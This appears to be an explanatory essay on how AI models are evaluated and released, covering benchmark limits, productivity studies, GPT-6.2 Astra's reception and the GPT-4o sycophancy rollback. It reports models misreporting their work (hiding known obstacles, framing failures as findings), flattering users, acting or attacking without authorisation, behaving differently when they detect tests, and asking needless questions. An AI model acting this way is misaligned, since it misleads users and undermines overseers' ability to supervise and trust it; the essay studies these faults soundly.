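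A pairwise comparison ranks two outputs, but work usually has to meet a minimum standard. The Remote Labor Index, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is meant to apply such a standard to real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video animation. Human evaluators compare each AI agent's result with a paid professional's version and pass it only if it is at least as good. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Progress has been fast, since the best agent passed on only 2.5% when the index began. But a client could not tell from Fable 5's first place that it fell short on about five projects in six. The standard is strict, though, and some clients would accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

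Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tested agents on 322 jobs that people had already completed to the client's satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job, and a job counted as incomplete if the agent missed even one critical criterion. Under rules like this, a model that rarely misses a criterion can still fail many jobs. If a job has ten critical criteria and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only about 60% of such jobs. A rater might well like a result that meets nine of the ten criteria, even though the client would send it back.

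### Small errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies when a model carries out a long task one step at a time. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish a 50-step task correctly about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

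| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A rater panel that judges single steps would hardly notice the difference between a model that gets 98% of steps right and one that gets 99% right. Suppose raters always prefer a correct output to one with an error, and otherwise choose at random. Only the more reliable model gets the step right in 1.98% of pairs, and only the less reliable one does in 0.98%, so the better model's win rate is 50.5%. By the formula for rater panels, a developer would need about 78,000 independent votes to detect that lead, and a slightly friendlier tone in the other model could easily reverse it. Yet over 50 steps, the more reliable model finishes 61% of its tasks and the other finishes 36%.

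Real tasks are more forgiving in one way, because a model or its user can notice and fix mistakes. If they fix half of the errors, a model with 98% reliability does as well as one with 99% whose errors are never fixed. But errors can cause more errors, as when a wrong figure on the first page of a spreadsheet spreads to all the others. How well a model recovers, and whether it tells the user that something went wrong, can therefore matter as much as how often it makes mistakes.

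### Newly broken cases

A newly broken case is a task that the old model did correctly and the new one does not. Averages hide these cases. Suppose a developer tests two models on the same tasks, and the share they get right rises from 80% to 84%. The results might break down like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 74% | 6% (newly broken) |
| Old model wrong | 10% (newly fixed) | 10% |

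If a firm has 200 prompts that resemble the test, 12 would stop working and 20 others would start. But a firm that has spent months tuning its prompts has probably kept only those that work. The new model fails 6 of every 80 tasks that the old one got right, so if all 200 prompts worked before, about 15 would stop working and none would start.

A developer can't tell from the two averages how many cases broke. With scores of 80% and 84%, the share could be from zero to 16%, and if the two models' errors were unrelated it would be 12.8%. To find out, the developer has to compare the models task by task. Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied this problem in image-recognition programs in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) and called these cases "negative flips". To reduce them, they trained the new model to stay close to the old one on examples that the old one had got right.

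A newly broken case usually does more harm than an old failure. If a model has never been able to read handwritten invoices, the firm will have a person read them. But if it has read printed invoices correctly for a year, nobody is likely to be checking those any more.

Averages can also hide a weakness in a whole field. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a software company that chose by overall score would have bought the weaker model for its purposes.

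### The cost of checking and repairing

Raters stop once they have voted, but someone who uses the output for work has to check it and put it right. Ignoring the time the model itself takes, and assuming that the person redoes every rejected output from scratch,

time with the model = time to check + share rejected × time to do the task alone

Suppose an accountant needs 60 minutes to write a report. If checking the model's version takes 15 minutes and the accountant rejects 30% of them and writes those from scratch, the average time per report is 15 + 0.3 × 60, or 33 minutes. If checking takes 30 minutes and the accountant rejects 60%, the average is 66 minutes, which is longer than working without the model. Convincing wrong answers are especially harmful because they take longer to detect or go unnoticed.

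OpenAI's *GDPval* study provides real figures for this calculation. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that would take a person four to seven hours on average. Models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group compared the results blind. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which they published 220. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons.

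The researchers also estimated how much time a model would save. Their experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check a model's version. GPT-5 matched or beat the human expert about 39% of the time. If the expert checks every output and redoes the 61% that fall short, a task takes about 360 minutes on average, including the model's time, a saving of only 11%. If the same outputs took twice as long to check, the expert would be slower with the model than without it. The calculation is rather pessimistic, because people can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and today's models are much better than GPT-5. But it shows how strongly the time saved depends on checking time, which win rates don't measure.

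GDPval has other limits, most of which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only work done on a computer. Each task came with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model had one attempt. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants, and the client changes the request after seeing a draft. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a second expert would often have chosen the other output.

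Later versions rely less openly on human experts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, built GDPval-AA from the 220 published tasks and had an AI model choose the winner of each pair. That is much cheaper, but OpenAI's own automatic judge agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI now also uses an internal GDPval v2, whose results are hard for outsiders to check. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also object to the choice of occupations. They argue that a field's share of the economy is a poor guide to where advanced models will matter, and their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields such as chip design and biology instead. The objection is reasonable for someone tracking the most advanced models, but a property manager would learn more from the occupations GDPx leaves out.

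### Does the work go faster?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

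With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The margin of error was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but the whole range was a slowdown. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so much of the time they spent prompting, waiting and reading produced nothing they could use. If experienced people can misjudge the effect on their own work this badly, a developer can't safely use an approving vote or review to measure time saved.

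The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. These programmers knew their projects very well, which left little for a model to add, and the tools date from early 2025. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and suspects the real gain is larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

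METR also examined code quality in its *Research Update* (2025), which had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from the same kind of project. The code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for them to merge into the software's official version. Common problems included missing tests and documentation, and code that was hard to maintain.

METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from a well-known coding benchmark. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. To account for how strict the reviewers were, METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, the models' scores were still about 24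 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests. The models had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human programmer would, and given that chance, some might have fixed the problems quickly.

Benchmarks have begun to include this kind of judgement. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a highest score of 49.1%, for Fable 5.2.

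### Two models level on an index and 17 points apart at work

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work in October 2026. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the staff's requirements on average.

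Despite the score of 65%, every output would have been rejected by Epoch or sent back for changes, and somebody would have had to find each mistake first. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements, so they may have done less than 65% of the work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about what those models could do, which might have impressed a reader who saw only the write-up.

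Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic it was asked to make in Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer drew a clean and simple chart. But Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when people graded the work by hand, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also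 preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to have them grade their own work.

This is a small test at one organisation. With 11 equally weighted tasks, a change of 50 points on a single task would move the average by 4 or 5 points, so the 17-point gap could come largely from a few tasks. The result does not show that Fable 5.2 is 17 points better at office work in general. But a firm choosing between the two from the index alone would have seen no sign of a gap.

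### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Astra as a model "for your hardest projects", but some prominent early testers said they could hardly use it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores were excellent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises the scores in OpenAI's announcement. Three Chinese technology outlets report more scores: 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) and 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026).

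| Test | What it covers | Astra's result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in many steps | 5.5 points above Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost | Newsroom America |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work | 9 points above GPT-6 Astra | Newsroom America |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive games | 100%, the first model to achieve this | 新智元 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 62, second to Fable 5.2 with 65 | 极客公园 |
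| GDPval v2 | OpenAI's internal test of professional work | 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra | 爱范儿 |
| AA-3D | Three-dimensional design | First, with 1318 points on the Elo scale | 爱范儿 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Programming | No better than GPT-6 Astra | 爱范儿 |

This case shows that benchmark scores can miss the same things that preference votes miss, such as whether a long task stays on course and how much the user has to supervise it. It doesn't show a model winning a popular vote and then failing, because these scores came mostly from benchmarks. AA-3D uses the scale that developers use for pairwise comparisons, and Astra's 47-point lead over Fable 5.2 would correspond to a win rate of about 57%, but there is no evidence that a large panel preferred Astra overall before its release.

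极客公园 reported that Matt Shumer, who had tested the model, called it basically unusable eight minutes after the launch. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, found it very unstable and strange, and thought it was OpenAI's first leading model since GPT-4.5 that wasn't a clear improvement. Theo Browne, who had been very enthusiastic about GPT-5.6, called this OpenAI's worst model launch ever. His earlier enthusiasm makes his criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the company.

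*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) lists complaints shared by several early testers: the models went round in unproductive loops, gave up on tasks too soon and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. Browne had a long-running project to rewrite the software for the programming language TypeScript in another language, Rust. 新智元 reports that Astra worked on it for seven days without progress. According to Keverenge, days of attempted improvements left a project running worse than before.

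Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, quotes part of a feedback letter that Browne sent OpenAI before the release. Browne had asked Astra for a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. After two hours it stopped and waited for an answer to this question: "does r24's reviewer write it's clips to 24_g521.mp4 or 24_p11.mp4?" Browne could not have known, because the file names came from the model's internal work. A rater comparing two finished levels would never have seen this question, but a person who left the model running overnight would have found almost nothing done in the morning.

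A habit that annoys users may still raise a model's benchmark score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes GDPx's makers on the benchmark's alignment tasks, which test whether a model acts within its users' wishes. Astra scored 37.6% and the previous best model 9.3%, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and didn't leak personal data. It is sensible to ask before changing a patient's record, but not to ask about a file name the user has never seen. Nobody has shown that the two behaviours have the same cause, but a test that rewards questions whether or not they are useful could encourage both.

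OpenAI's own tests had found a related fault. Its system card, a document about a model's safety and abilities, has a section on "blocker deception". According to the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This makes a long task much harder to supervise. A user who isn't told that a database was unavailable, for example, can't deal with it at once, and has to check everything or risk passing on incomplete work. The system card also reports that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may not behave the same way in tests and at work.

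The complaints are anecdotes from a small number of people with large audiences. Nobody counted how often the faults occurred, and a bad week on one unusually difficult project is weak evidence of how the model performs in ordinary use. Some testers were impressed. 爱范儿 describes a detailed 3D demonstration by the programmer Eric Provencher and a walkable Cinderella castle with fireworks and boats by another user. In one comparison, Astra made a scene of a fishing boat among glaciers in about 41 minutes for $8.20, while Fable 5.2 took nearly two hours and cost $81.10. Even Browne praised the model's ability to find problems that others missed, its 3D and game design, its computer use and its improved code.

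Willison's own results were mixed too. Astra's animation of the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot was not as good as those from Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Astra completed the everyday task of making a video to compare two of the animations. Perhaps much of the disagreement arises because people asked for different things. A 3D scene is finished when it looks right, which the person who ordered it can see immediately, but a week of changes to a large program requires steady progress and readable reports.

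OpenAI partly accepted the criticism. On launch day, Sam Altman called the models' intelligence extraordinary but wrote that the company had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with". Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them, Keverenge reports. Sottiaux also said OpenAI still wanted to improve the models' creative taste and ease of use.

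The late changes may explain some of the complaints. Browne wrote the letter before the release, and the version that went on sale may have been better. Epoch published its results on launch day, so it may also have missed the changes. But the changes probably don't explain all of the complaints. Nine days after the launch, Kan and colleagues ranked Astra first on GDPx but described it as bad at software engineering. A day later, Mowshowitz wrote that most of the feedback was negative, though people who comment on a new model aren't a random sample of its users. And if OpenAI changed the model substantially in the last few days before release, early testers had little time to discover whether the changes had broken anything else.

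### Faults outside the model

People use a model as part of a product, which also includes the servers, the hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, and settings such as how long the model works on an answer. Any of these can get worse while the model stays the same. Votes on the model won't reveal the decline, just as votes on the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick didn't measure the version that people downloaded.

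Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of such faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers complaints about Claude models in August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third interfered with how the software chose the next word.

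Anthropic's tests missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The three faults also overlapped and affected different servers at different rates. One user could get very poor responses while another noticed nothing, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they couldn't simply look up the failures. The company said that it never reduces a model's quality because of high demand.

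In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code.

| Change | Intended benefit | What went wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning when someone returned after an hour's break | Faster restart | A bug kept deleting it at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
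| An instruction to write less | Shorter answers | Worse code | 16 to 20 April |

Each change had a sensible purpose, and someone judging a single answer might have preferred the result because it arrived sooner or was easier to read. The deletion bug would have been particularly hard to find in a pairwise comparison. It appeared only after a person had left a conversation for more than an hour and come back to it, which a rater with a few seconds per answer never does. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance, and then withdrew the instruction.

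## What should a developer do when the signals disagree?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some of its expert testers thought the update felt slightly off. It had done well in other tests, and users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

At that time, OpenAI checked a release candidate in four main ways. Its "offline evaluations" ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model. Safety tests looked mainly for help that a malicious user could misuse. Finally, a live experiment gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A bad result in the safety tests could block a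 release. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but mostly to track its progress.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those that had earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

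The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the live experiment. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The expert testers complained mostly about tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those complaints, but decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users between 24 and 25 April. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have caused new faults.

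Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said users in the live experiment had preferred the candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

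OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but didn't record it as a finding. The people making the decision may then have seen a vague complaint about style, even though their colleagues had already identified the fault.

### Why two good results were weak evidence

A good result is evidence against a fault only if the fault would have made that result less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of release candidates have a serious hidden fault, and that expert testers object to 60% of the faulty ones and 15% of the sound ones. After an objection, the chance that the candidate is faulty is

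(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.195, or about 31%

Without an objection it would be about 5%.

If a live experiment can't detect the fault, faulty and sound candidates are equally likely to do well in it, so a good result leaves the chance at 31%. Repeating the experiment with a thousand times as many users would show very precisely how much people like the model, but the chance would still be 31%. Good results from offline evaluations that don't test for the fault wouldn't change it either.

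For sycophancy, the live result may even have been a bad sign. If users enjoy the fault, a faulty candidate is more likely than a sound one to pass the live experiment. If 90% of faulty candidates and 70% of sound ones pass, for example, a pass raises the chance of a fault from 31% to 36%.

The training made this worse because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to test it. If users reward flattery, the training makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better on the test.

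A live experiment can detect sycophancy if the developer measures it. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI took a random sample of the model's answers from early live experiments and checked how many were sycophantic. It could have done the same in April. Sycophancy was well known by then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022.

A 31% chance of a fault means the candidate is probably sound, but the right decision depends on how much harm a faulty release would do compared with a delay. If a delay would reliably find and fix the fault, the developer should delay whenever a faulty release would do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as the delay. When hundreds of millions of people use a model, some of them for health advice, a faulty release would easily exceed that threshold for a week's delay.

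### Four decision rules

The simplest way for a developer to combine the signals is to score the model on each one and require a minimum weighted total. Alternatively, the developer can let a poor result on any one signal block release, or list particular faults in advance and refuse to release a model that fails a test for one of them. The developer can also stage the rollout, releasing the model to a small group first and withdrawing it if a chosen measure crosses a limit.

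The table applies these rules to 1,000 imaginary candidates, 100 of which have the same hidden fault. All 1,000 did well in offline evaluations and live experiments. The testers behave as in the example above. A test designed for this fault catches 80% of the faulty candidates and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The staged rollout uses the same test on real conversations.

| Rule | Faulty models that reach everyone (of 100) | Sound models held up or withdrawn (of 900) |
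|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 100 | 0 |
| Veto for any signal | 40 | 135 |
| Veto for named faults | 20 | 45 |
| Staged rollout with a trigger | 20, while the first group also gets the other 80 | 45 |

The weighted total does so badly because high scores on some signals can offset any objection from another. If offline evaluations and the live experiment each count for 40% and both give the candidate 90 out of 100, it already has 72 points. With a pass mark of 70, it would pass even if the testers gave it zero. A weighted total works better when all the signals measure roughly the same thing, because averaging them then reduces random error.

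Letting any signal block a release protects users from more faults, but it also delays more sound releases as the developer adds signals. If four signals each independently block 15% of sound candidates, the developer will delay 48% of its sound releases. The result also depends heavily on the testers. Some people dislike any change, perhaps because they had become used to the old model. If the testers object to half of all sound candidates, an objection raises the chance of a fault only from 10% to 12%, and the developer delays 450 sound releases to stop 60 faulty ones. The developer can find such testers by giving people the current model under a new name and counting how often each person complains that it has become worse.

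A veto for named faults looks best in the table only because the list already included the fault. The same rule would have let the GPT-4o update through in April 2025, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Developers therefore have to add new faults to the list as people discover them. Some entries can be upper limits on scores that are otherwise good, like the limit Meta set for its automatic judge.

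In a staged rollout, the first group bears the risk. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a first stage of 1% would have exposed about 5 million people. That is much better than exposing everyone, but the measure used to decide whether to stop the rollout has to detect the fault. Thumbs-down ratings or falling use would probably not have stopped a model that people liked and came back to. The developer should also decide before the rollout begins what result would stop it, because it is tempting to explain away a bad number once the model is public.

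The developer also needs a good version to go back to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced HH with a version from March, called GG, which was itself sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are a reason not to assume that the rollback ended the problem, although they don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and the withdrawn update was available for only a few days.

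### Should testers be able to overrule the numbers?

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let evaluations and live experiments overrule its hands-on testers. OpenAI largely agreed. It concluded that the testers had noticed something its other measures couldn't detect, and promised to block releases on such evidence even when a live experiment looks good. The best argument for letting testers' concerns block a release is that people who use a model freely can notice a fault nobody has thought to measure.

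There are also good arguments against it. The GPT-4o update is famous because the testers were right. If they had objected to five earlier updates that turned out to be fine, few people outside the company would know, so one case can't show how reliable they are. Experts also disagree a great deal about quality, as the designers in TASTE did. And a handful of employees may want something different from what users want. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the *Times* that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly true, though people can also return to something that harms them.

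The reaction to GPT-5 shows how hard it is to tell a fault from a matter of taste. Experts who compared it with GPT-4o found it safer for people in distress, but some users complained that it was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. A tester who preferred a warm chatbot might have objected to GPT-5 as strongly as others had objected to HH.

A developer could reasonably let testers' objections delay a release long enough to investigate them, but not block it permanently. The testers would have to say what they think is wrong, and someone would then measure it, which needn't take long. Suppose 5% of the old model's answers contain excessive praise and the testers suspect that the new model has doubled this to 10%. By the rule of thumb for live experiments, the developer would need about 440 answers from each version, taken from different users. At two minutes per answer,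 one person could read all 880 in about 30 hours, without knowing which version produced each one. If the share has doubled, the developer can weigh that increase against the favourable measurements. If it hasn't, the testers were probably reacting to something else, and the developer can ask them what it was.

Some objections are too vague to test like this. The developer then has to rely on the testers' track record, which it can do only if it has written down their earlier objections and what happened after each release. It should also write down which releases they approved, because testers who never object don't help it decide.

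### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, announce even small updates and state their known limitations, and sometimes offer an "alpha" phase that interested users could join.

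OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests, at least for its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052 on prepared conversations, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early live experiments, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score to train the model. If the same kind of automatic judge produced all of these scores, they could all miss the same problems, so it would be useful to have people check some of the answers.

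In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and for conversations with people in a mental health crisis. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on both than the version it replaced. The share of acceptable answers fell from 98.6% to 94.5% for emotional reliance and from 94.4% to 88.3% for mental health, which means the share of unacceptable answers roughly quadrupled in the first test and doubled in the second. OpenAI called the declines slight and released the model.

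The decision is easier to defend than it looks from those ratios. The test conversations were deliberately difficult and often included bad answers from earlier models. GPT-5.1 Instant still did far better on them than the August version. In the live experiment, it seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but neither result was reliable. Bad answers to people in distress are rare, so a small experiment contains very few of them.

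The more deliberate GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on emotional reliance in the prepared conversations but clearly better in the live experiment. Both results may be correct, because the prepared conversations are close to the worst case and the live experiment covers ordinary use. A developer who averaged them would miss that the model had improved for most people but might have become worse for those most at risk.

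OpenAI faced a similar case in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Instant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did slightly worse on emotional reliance in simulated conversations, which could have been chance, and that bad answers did not increase in the live experiment. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the difference. The model had also become significantly worse at refusing sexual content, and OpenAI added a filter outside the model to address this. A filter can be a reasonable alternative to blocking a release when software can recognise the fault in a single answer, but it would be much less useful against flattery that builds up over weeks.

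In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz criticised the mental health and reliance tests that OpenAI ran on another model in the series because they checked only whether an answer broke company policy. An answer can follow the policy and still be bad for the user, for example by agreeing too readily that a friend is to blame for a quarrel.

Anthropic also measures sycophancy in new models. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), its automated audit ran about 4,000 investigations of each model. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Outsiders can use such scores to compare two versions, but they can't tell from them how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

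It isn't clear whether OpenAI ran the alpha phase it had promised. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, according to NeuronFeed, but a partner programme isn't open to every interested user. OpenAI was also still under pressure to increase use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

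The strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its release came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

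The cancellation was a response to specific faults. OpenAI had introduced a new set of tests with GPT-6 Astra, which included whether a model stays within what users have authorised. The cancellation therefore doesn't show that a tester's feeling that something was slightly off would now be enough for a veto.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision to scrap the model but argued that governments should assess such models, because a company loses money when it holds one back. Some users had already promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson added that models already on the market also carry risk. In simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, although OpenAI's own tests had found it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It often seemed to detect that it was in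 a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use. Still, an outside tester who chooses different tests is more likely to find faults that the developer's own tests miss.
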